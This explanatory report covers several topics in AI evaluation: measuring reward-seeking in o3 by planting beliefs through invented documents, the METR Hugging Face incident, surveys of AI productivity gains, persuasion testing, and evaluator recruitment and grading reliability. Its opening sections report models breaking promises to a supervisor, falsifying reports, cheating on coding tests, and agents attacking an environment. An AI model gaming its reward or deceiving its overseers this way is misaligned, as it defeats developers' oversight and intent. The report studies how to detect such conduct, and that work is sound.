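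*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to seek high scores from the program that scores their work in training, even when this conflicts with what users or developers want. It tests for this motive, which it calls reward-seeking, by changing what a model believes instead of interpreting what it writes. Reward-seeking is hard to see in normal use because a reward-seeking model and one that tries to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the scoring program rewards the intended behaviour.

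They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the scoring program rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the program rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. The documents described only what the program rewarded and what the leadership wanted. They never showed a model acting on either, so the copies had no example to imitate.

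Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that they needed to finish the task. The researchers measured how often each copy broke its promise. They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, one saved early and one late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Believes scoring rewards finishing | Believes scoring rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
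| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

A model taught only that the scoring program favors a certain style of code may assume that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. Højmark and colleagues found this problem in early trials, when the result was roughly the same whichever party the documents described. Teaching the model that the scoring program and another party have opposite preferences removes that explanation.

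Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models with known aims. They trained three models to please the scoring program, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and measured each on four sets of coding tasks. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the scoring program on three of the four sets. They think the training hadn't fully overcome the original model's leanings. This is plausible, since the model had moved towards users, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

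The next check came closer to testing expert judgement. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, training to cheat raised the scoring program's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. Their impression matched the measurement, but with only two models, a random guess would have matched half the time.

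Højmark and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on a model's written reasoning. A model can act on a belief without mentioning it, and the reasoning it writes often doesn't lead clearly to its actions. In another set of tests, the two versions of o3 reasoned about the scoring in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contained the action without the reasoning.

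The experiment also has weaknesses. Training on the documents may change more than one belief. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because both drew attention to honesty, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either copy's rate alone. Finding no difference would also be ambiguous, since the scoring might not affect the model's behavior, or the model might not have learned what the documents say. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, and their evidence about change during training comes from a single run.

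The method also doesn't reveal a model's ultimate aim. A model might seek a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. A model with either aim would respond to the documents in the same way. It is still useful for a developer to know that a model's honesty depends on what it thinks is rewarded, because this gives the developer a reason to expect trouble when the scoring is absent or wrong.

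A similar experiment could test METR's explanation of the Hugging Face attack. In a sealed copy of the original environment, researchers could give some agents a full description of how ExploitGym is scored and withhold it from others. Agents with the description should attack much less often if the attacks were mainly meant to learn about the scoring, but the description should make little difference if agents attacked to get solutions.

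METR couldn't run this test on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

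## Can professionals judge how far AI speeds their work or persuades others?

Programmers might seem well placed to say how much faster AI makes them, since they watch their own work all day. AI developers have a reason to ask them. Anthropic, for example, worries that very fast progress in AI research could threaten international security, and it has set a capability threshold for models that cause such progress. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace.

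### What Anthropic asked its staff

In one of two staff surveys about Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One said it could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if someone discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. If discussion can change the answers, they depend partly on how respondents interpret the question.

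Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the other survey, a poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. When it had asked 16 people about the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, they estimated gains ranging from 30% to 700%.

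In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude. Some questions in the *Claude at Work Survey* rely on memory, including one that asks what percentage of respondents' work had involved AI twelve months earlier.

Anthropic gave the surveys limited weight. It decided that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold mainly because the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers in daily work. The Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgement after talking to employees and observing their research. In June, Anthropic combined staff estimates of productivity with data on usage and output, and concluded that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 again relied on everyday use and on internal measures, many of them secret, so staff opinion still matters even without a survey.

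In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller or different than people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic looked mainly at positive claims, so it could easily have missed contributions that staff underrated.

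### Programmers who were slower but felt faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that tested how well programmers could judge AI's effect on their speed. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared these forecasts with the time the tasks took. They also collected predictions from economists and machine-learning researchers.

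| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but every group had wrongly predicted a speedup. The outside experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and Becker and colleagues offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer, yet they overestimated the benefit more than the programmers did. Virologists similarly overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory.

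The programmers were good at the closely related task of forecasting how long each piece of work would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. This looks like fractionated expertise. A programmer learns every day how long tasks take, but does each task only once, either with AI or without, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Each programmer in the trial finished about 15 tasks on average, too few to notice a 19% difference by feel when the tasks vary in difficulty.

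Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model, and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that effort explained the slowdown.

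The slowdown finding is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and that they already knew very well. But the trial shows that skilled people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

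METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One finished none of the tasks where the coin flip ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Other programmers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how many hours a task had taken.

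METR thinks that the programmers withheld the tasks AI helps with most, and that the true speed-up is therefore larger than the trial found. This argument depends on programmers knowing which tasks those are. They might, since a person can overestimate the benefit of AI on every task and still rank the tasks correctly. The averages from the first trial don't show whether programmers can do this. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade people to submit all their tasks.

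In the meantime, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed both their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was that they worked three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

People can accurately report a gain in speed that adds little value. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so they could truthfully say AI made them 3.9 times as fast. But nobody would have spent three weeks building the website by hand, because it wasn't worth that much time. METR recommends asking about value for this reason, though people find value harder to estimate than speed.

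Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could inspect the finished work of two of them, and it is confident that both overstated the gain. The sample is also unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

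Respondents also thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be correct. But the programmers in the trial had also believed AI was speeding them up.

METR suggests that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues instead of asking people about themselves. Managers see more of the finished work and may be less likely to confuse ease with speed. But they also never see the same team do the same work without AI, so companies should check their estimates too.

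### Faster coding and finished products

Speeding up one step of a job usually speeds up the whole job by much less. Suppose a new feature takes ten hours, three for writing the code and seven for deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI makes the writing four times as fast, the feature takes 7.75 hours, which is 1.3 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the whole job would be only 1.4 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports running into it because its staff now produce so much code that review has become a bottleneck.

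The same thing happened at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, which the company would measure by counting merged pull requests (code changes it had accepted). He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, and the requests got larger.

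Not all of that rise came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was 1.46 times as many requests with AI. Two other methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18% for starting to use AI. Neither was clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The exact effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

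The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of requests, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring, but this is a rough measure of quality. A manager who looked only at the number of requests would be right that it had doubled but would miss the change in how the company checked its code.

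Reviewers may be paying less attention elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed those written with AI less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of requests, including those with no sign of AI.

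*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the gains from writing code to releasing software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%, interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that developers using the tools started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

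Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the steps that people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic formula with this elasticity, and with equal weight on the two inputs, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI does and H is the work people do. Both start at 1, so output does too. Doubling A while people do the same amount raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%, because people's work would limit everything else. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the limit would move if AI took over more of the people's steps.

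Even if a programmer is right to report writing code nearly three times as fast, a company would therefore be badly wrong to expect nearly three times as many products. To judge how much output will rise, somebody has to see the whole process, including the reviewers and the eventual users.

### What would a fourfold gain do to AI progress?

Anthropic's threshold is about the pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as people's work. Researchers who have ideas four times as fast still need computers to test them. Anthropic estimates that its staff's fourfold productivity gain makes overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times as large. If the pace is proportional to a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

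Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It uses a demanding definition of a fourfold gain, in which AI helps the company as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. With the same computing power for experiments, algorithms would then improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. On these assumptions, a 5.3-fold gain, rather than a 40-fold one, would double the pace of AI progress.

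Redwood doesn't believe that Anthropic has a fourfold gain in this sense, and guesses that it is about 1.55-fold, with low confidence. The staff may have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, which would imply a much smaller gain. The two organisations therefore disagree about what the survey measured and how productivity affects progress, and surveying more people wouldn't resolve either disagreement. Redwood wants Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it. It also wants Anthropic to survey employees who understand the different meanings of a productivity gain, who needn't be the best researchers.

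In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate based on ratings from its own models rather than staff opinion. It found that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Redwood had already warned that the share of work AI does is hard to convert into a speed-up. If that 26% of the work had previously taken 26% of people's time and now took none, with everything else unchanged, the same total work would go about 1.35 times as fast.

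Ratings made by models also need checking. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic had a model judge whether Claude or a human researcher had proposed the better next step. At 129 moments chosen because the researcher had gone off course, the judge rated Mythos Preview's step better 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, it rated the models' steps better only about 20% of the time. The score depended heavily on which moments Anthropic chose. The share of research that Claude "led" could depend just as heavily on what the raters count as leading.

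Anthropic has a better source of ground truth in problems its engineers have already solved. In its CoBench test, a model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at some earlier date, and has to find the cause of a problem. A second model then compares the answer with the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The 85% threshold is itself a judgement, but the test doesn't rely on staff guessing how a month without AI would have gone.

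### Political professionals and persuasion

Some developers also test whether their models can manipulate people. In September 2026, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people being persuaded were simulated and partly because models now score too high on the test for their scores to distinguish them. Evaluators could ask people who run political campaigns whether the messages would work on real voters.

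Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested how well political professionals judge messages written for ordinary campaigns. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), staff from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations and members of the public predicted how effective 172 messages on 21 political issues would be. The professionals did no better than the public, and Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance.

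An average like this can hide differences in the kinds of mistakes people make. Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, asked experts to predict which interventions would strengthen democratic attitudes in the United States. Practitioners were better at recognising interventions that worked, while academics were better at rejecting those that didn't. A developer screening for dangerous messages would probably prefer the practitioners' kind of error, since a false alarm would only mean running another test.

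Experienced campaign professionals rarely learn what a particular message did. A campaign sends many messages while its opponents, the news and the economy also affect voters, and then gets a single election result. If the candidate wins, every message may seem to have worked. Donations and enthusiastic replies arrive sooner, but they come mostly from people who already agreed.

Experiments can give better feedback. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people, or about 800 per advertisement.

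Even a test of this size gives a noisy estimate of one advertisement's effect. Suppose 800 people see it, another 800 don't, and about half of each group support the candidate. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, so an advertisement that wins over 2 people in 100 could easily look useless or even harmful. Asking people's views beforehand or combining many tests can reduce the noise. A professional might learn to pick good messages by studying hundreds of results, but probably not by remembering a few striking successes.

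A developer could measure a model's persuasiveness directly in the same way. It could recruit volunteers, choose an ordinary policy question, and randomly assign people to read a message written by the model, one written by a campaign professional, or nothing on the subject. It would ask for their views immediately afterward and again a month later. Before the study, campaign professionals and members of the public could take a few minutes to predict the results. If the professionals predicted more accurately, the developer could ask them to choose which of a model's messages to test next. Otherwise, it could spend their fees on recruiting more volunteers.

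## How are evaluators recruited today?

The qualifications listed in OpenAI's open call for outside testers and the European Union's code for AI developers concentrate on training, experience and confidentiality. Neither document lists a record of accurate judgement. A developer could test for this by, for example, asking campaign professionals to predict the effects of messages whose effects it already knew, and hiring the ones who predicted best.

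### Outside testers, government institutes and contractors

OpenAI (2023) invited specialists in 26 fields, from chemistry to child safety, to join its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outsiders it could pay to test its models. It looked for people with demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety, no conflicts of interest, and fluency in more than one language, and it wanted a variety of backgrounds and countries in the group. Applicants didn't need technical ability or experience with AI. OpenAI took applications until December 2023 and planned to pick members for each project according to fit. A member might work as little as five hours a year, under a non-disclosure agreement.

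According to the white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's staff first decide what they want to know about a model and who might misuse it, then choose testers to match. OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own when testing GPT-4, but gave more weight to misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The testers can be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms. They record each finding, usually rate its risk, and may note how they decided on the rating.

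These criteria suit a search for unknown problems. For example, red-teamers discovered that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, which OpenAI's staff could confirm by listening. When someone else can check a red-teamer's reports, it hardly matters how often they are wrong, and a varied group will probably find more problems. The criteria are less suitable for choosing people to rate how much a model would help an attacker, because those ratings are harder to check.

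OpenAI also planned to favour new perspectives in later campaigns. This brings in fresh ideas, but someone who tests one model for five hours and isn't invited back never builds a record that could show how accurate their ratings are.

In its account of its early work, the AI Security Institute explains what it uses experts for but not how it chooses them. The experts write marking guides, score answers so that staff can calibrate automatic graders, and probe models. When the institute needs a human baseline, it recruits experts or non-experts depending on which kind of attacker it is worried about. It brings in most of its experts late, after automated tests that take a few days. Some expert red-teaming follows if the results are worrying, and full expert red-teaming, which can take weeks, comes last. Usually only one expert tries each scenario, so the institute can't tell whether another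 would have reached the same verdict.

Contractors also recruit by background. SecureBio required at least a year of graduate-level research from the virologists who wrote its test, and Amazon's graders had doctorates or long careers in security. SecureBio had other virologists review every question, so its choice of writers mattered less. Amazon had no comparable way to check its graders' probabilities.

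### What the EU's code requires

The EU's rules on evaluators are in a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to evaluation teams that "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk". (Systemic risks include biological attacks, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.) It lists three "indicative qualifications":

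1. a background that bears on the risk, in the form of "a PhD, peer-reviewed and recognised publications", or similar experience as a researcher or engineer
2. having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or "widely used"
3. "three years of work-experience" in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent study or work that provides transferable knowledge

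A virologist who greatly overestimated how many unaided novices would complete the laboratory trial could still meet the first or third of these criteria, while a superforecaster whose prediction was much closer would probably meet none. The Code gives a company no reason to hire the superforecaster, although it could, because the list is only indicative.

The second qualification comes closest to measuring skill at evaluation, but a widely used test can still be inaccurate. Someone who helped create *Humanity's Last Exam* could qualify, even though later audits found errors in its answer key.

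Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. These evaluators need "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk", technical skill and experience in testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets if they will see any. If a signatory searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find anyone qualified, it may go ahead without them. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

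Because of this exception, stricter qualifications could lead to less outside scrutiny. If the Code also required a proven record of accuracy, few evaluators would qualify at first, and more companies could truthfully report that they had found nobody. Rewarding such a record would be a safer first step than requiring one.

The *Position Statement* from interface, a think tank, calls for the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators to ensure that they are competent and independent. Accreditors could test evaluators' judgement or only recheck their degrees and years of work.

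### What developers disclose about their experts

Readers of a system card can judge an evaluator's qualifications only if the developer describes them. STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers for the qualifications and affiliations of graders and, if the test is unpublished, of whoever wrote the answer key. For full credit, a developer must also disclose how many graders it used, how it recruited them and how it settled their disagreements. For a human baseline, it must report the number of participants, their fields, their education or experience, and anything about recruitment that might have biased the sample.

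The standard includes invented examples of good disclosure. In one, a company recruits five graders with doctorates in microbiology through an expert network (typically a firm that supplies specialists for a fee) and trains them for two hours. A reader would learn how these graders were qualified, recruited and trained, but not whether they had ever graded accurately.

In another example, the graders' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is 0.81. The formula is

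α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so these graders disagreed about a fifth as much as they would have by chance. That is useful evidence of consistency, but not of accuracy.

The standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues requires developers who use a program to grade answers to state whether they compared its marks with those of human experts or another program. It has no similar requirement to check human graders against anything except one another. If the experts share an error, a program calibrated to match them will probably repeat it, and comparing the two won't reveal the error.

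Three of the standard's creators later checked how well developers' reports met it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. At least one report satisfied 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but no report came close to that on any single test. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report satisfied 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report satisfied 5 of 19.

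The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not that it had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have equalled them on the other three.

Adding a baseline can also mislead if people and models took different versions of the test. OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of the virology test, with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%. The experts averaged 22% on the harder, standard version. When o3 later took that version, it scored 44%, so its lead was 22 percentage points, not the 37 implied by its first score.

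Three reports from spring 2025 can't show what developers disclose now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time. But incomplete baselines are common in other areas of AI too. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 tests of how well models interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. Unequal time limits can distort a comparison, and may have done so on the virology questions, where novices with models had longer than experts.

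For more detailed advice, McCaslin and colleagues refer developers to the 2025 guidance on human baselines by Wei and others. Citing it, they recommend that evaluators calculate in advance how many people they need and report the uncertainty in human scores as well as in the model's. Suppose a dozen virologists average 22% on a test, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 14% to 30%, so a model that scored 28% might not be better than the average virologist.

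### Who ends up in the pool

Recruiters may have few people to choose from. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that few people are currently proficient in developing biosecurity evaluations, which can require knowledge of both pathogens and language models. A team can instead combine people with different expertise, as Anthropic did when it paired biologists with specialists in using models. With so few candidates, a test's writers and reviewers may know each other and may have learned the same things from the same colleagues.

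Security clearance requirements narrow the pool of candidates further. Thurnherr and colleagues explain that some private-sector staff can get clearances, but companies struggle to work with classified material at scale and can't use the most sensitive material at all. They also warn against overestimating the need for clearances, because much of the work on biological risk tests ordinary abilities such as laboratory troubleshooting. Requiring a clearance for every role would exclude many good virologists from work that involves no classified material.

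An evaluator who depends on AI companies for income has a reason to please them. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that outside firms might produce favourable assessments to keep their customers. OpenAI's rule against conflicts of interest only partly addresses this, since someone who joins without a conflict could later come to rely on the fees. The risk is small for a professor who works five hours a year and much larger for a firm whose only customers are two or three AI companies. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could negotiate between evaluators and developers, which might make evaluators less dependent on any one company.

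Volunteers may also differ from the rest of their field. Suppose 20 of 100 virologists think AI greatly raises the risk of a biological attack, and they are three times as likely as the others to volunteer to test a model. About 43% of the volunteers would then hold that view (60 of 140, counting each worried virologist three times). OpenAI's preference for people passionate about AI safety could raise that share further. AI enthusiasts may also volunteer more often, and they might overrate a model's advice because they enjoy using it.

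Worried or enthusiastic recruits are not necessarily inaccurate. To check whether these attitudes affect ratings, a developer could, before showing recruits the model, ask how dangerous they expect it to be. If recruits who tried the same scenarios gave ratings that closely followed their expectations, the ratings would reflect the recruits' views more than the model's behavior.

### Experts who weren't sure what they were judging

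Even well-chosen experts can struggle if they don't understand the task. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks a researcher spent with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts were teaching specialists and the chatbot posed no danger, but the team divided the work much as an AI developer might. Experts would help set the marking criteria, and a language model would apply them to large numbers of answers.

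The developers drafted criteria from advice they found online, then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts often confused judging the chatbot with improving the criteria another model would use to judge it. One admitted that it took a while to work out what they were evaluating. The experts began to fully understand the automatic judge only when they saw sample scores with its explanations.

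Seeing the scores also helped the experts notice where the judge disagreed with them, so they made minor changes to clarify the wording and adjust the scales. They couldn't rerun the judge with the new wording to see whether its scores improved, and one expert asked for this kind of live feedback.

The team later asked experts to score whole conversations, but this proved too tedious, so the developers took over, confident that the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. A report on such a project could truthfully describe its criteria as developed with experts, even though people without that expertise had done much of the scoring. Developers should therefore disclose which judgements the experts made as well as the experts' qualifications.

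The interviews also suggest why experts agree to help. Some were curious about AI, and one valued being included as a sceptic. They trusted the project because colleagues at their own university ran it, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial one. This was one team at one university, but if biologists feel the same way, a government institute could recruit some who would turn down an AI company.

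### Do the usual criteria predict accuracy?

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether the most respected experts are the most accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and the control of animal and plant diseases. After brief introductions, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected each person, including themselves, to answer questions on the workshop's topic. They then answered 5 to 10 questions whose answers the organisers knew, discussed their estimates and answered again.

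Workshop participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. In each workshop, the correlation between participants' ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94, even though members of some groups knew little about each other beyond introductions of about a minute. More experienced participants also got higher ratings in every workshop.

But these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from -0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from -0.12 to 0.47 afterwards. None was statistically significant.

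This doesn't show that reputation is worthless, because a workshop with 21 people has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Combining all six workshops gives a correlation of nearly 0.2 between reputation and accuracy, both before and after discussion, which narrowly misses significance (p is about 0.06). At that level, a recruiter who always chose the better-regarded of two experts would get the more accurate one about 56% of the time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because 5 to 10 questions give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy.

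Burgman and colleagues also found that a group's average estimate was usually about as accurate as its most respected member's, or more accurate. But the comparison favours the group, because they used the group's average from after discussion and that member's answers from before it, and accuracy improved after discussion in every workshop.

The table combines these results with evidence from studies of other tasks.

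| Criterion | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate or similar training | On the virology test, virologists scored 22% and novices with the internet 5% | None of the 17 virologists was among the 15 most accurate people in the survey about the novice laboratory trial |
| Years of practice | Judgement improves with experience in weather forecasting, where feedback is quick | Experience made no difference to how well people detected lies |
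| Reputation | Burgman and colleagues' six workshops combined give a correlation with accuracy of nearly 0.2 | The correlation was not significant in any single workshop |
| Security clearance | People with clearances may know relevant facts that others don't | Intelligence analysts, who usually need one, are on Shanteau's list of poor performers |

The evidence on clearances is the weakest, because analysts may do badly for reasons unrelated to their clearances. The evidence on doctorates is more useful, because the value of a doctorate clearly depends on the role. Training in virology helps people answer hard virology questions, and presumably write them, but it didn't help them predict what novices could do.

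Developers can reasonably argue that credentials are the right filter for roles that depend mainly on knowledge. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. Their participants all had some relevant training or experience, so the workshops show that status does little to distinguish between specialists, but they don't test whether specialists know more than outsiders. Credentials are also quick to check, while a good test of judgement takes time to build. A doctorate or a few years of laboratory experience is probably a sensible requirement for a virologist writing questions that other virologists will review.

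The reply is much less convincing for forecasters and threshold judges, whose work depends on predicting what other people will do. Most of the top performers in the survey about the novice trial were superforecasters, and a company that required a doctorate in biology would probably have rejected most of them.

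## How can an expert be tested when there is no answer key?

A developer that wants to choose experts for their accuracy rather than their doctorates has to measure accuracy. The judgements it most needs to check can't be marked against known answers, because no laboratory will carry out a weapons plan to find out whether a grader scored it fairly. But the developer can have a grader score the same plan twice and see whether the scores match. It can also test experts on related questions that have known answers, or have several experts compare their reasons before they settle on a number. Psychologists and risk analysts have developed a formal method for each of these approaches.

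### Does a grader give the same plan the same score twice?

In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau argued that good judges must at least give different scores to different cases and similar scores to the same case when they see it again. A grader who gives every plan a 5 is perfectly consistent but can't tell the plans apart. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index combines the two requirements:

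index = discrimination / inconsistency

Suppose two graders each score three plans, then score them again some weeks later without realising that the plans are repeats.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader | 8 and 7 | 4 and 5 | 2 and 1 |
| Second grader | 8 and 3 | 4 and 7 | 5 and 2 |

Discrimination is the mean square between plans. The first grader's averages for the three plans are 7.5, 4.5 and 1.5, which differ from the overall average of 4.5 by 3, 0 and −3. The squared differences add up to 18. We multiply this by 2, because each plan has two scores, and divide by 2, which is one less than the number of plans, to get a discrimination of 18.

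Inconsistency is the mean square within plans. Each of the first grader's six scores is half a point from its plan's average, so the squared differences add up to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Dividing by the number of plans gives 0.5, and the index is 18 / 0.5 = 36. The same steps give the second grader about 2.67 / 7.17 = 0.37. The second grader's scores vary more within plans than between them.

Three plans are too few for a real test, because 5% of graders who scored at random would get an index above about 9.5. With 20 plans, that threshold falls to about 2.1.

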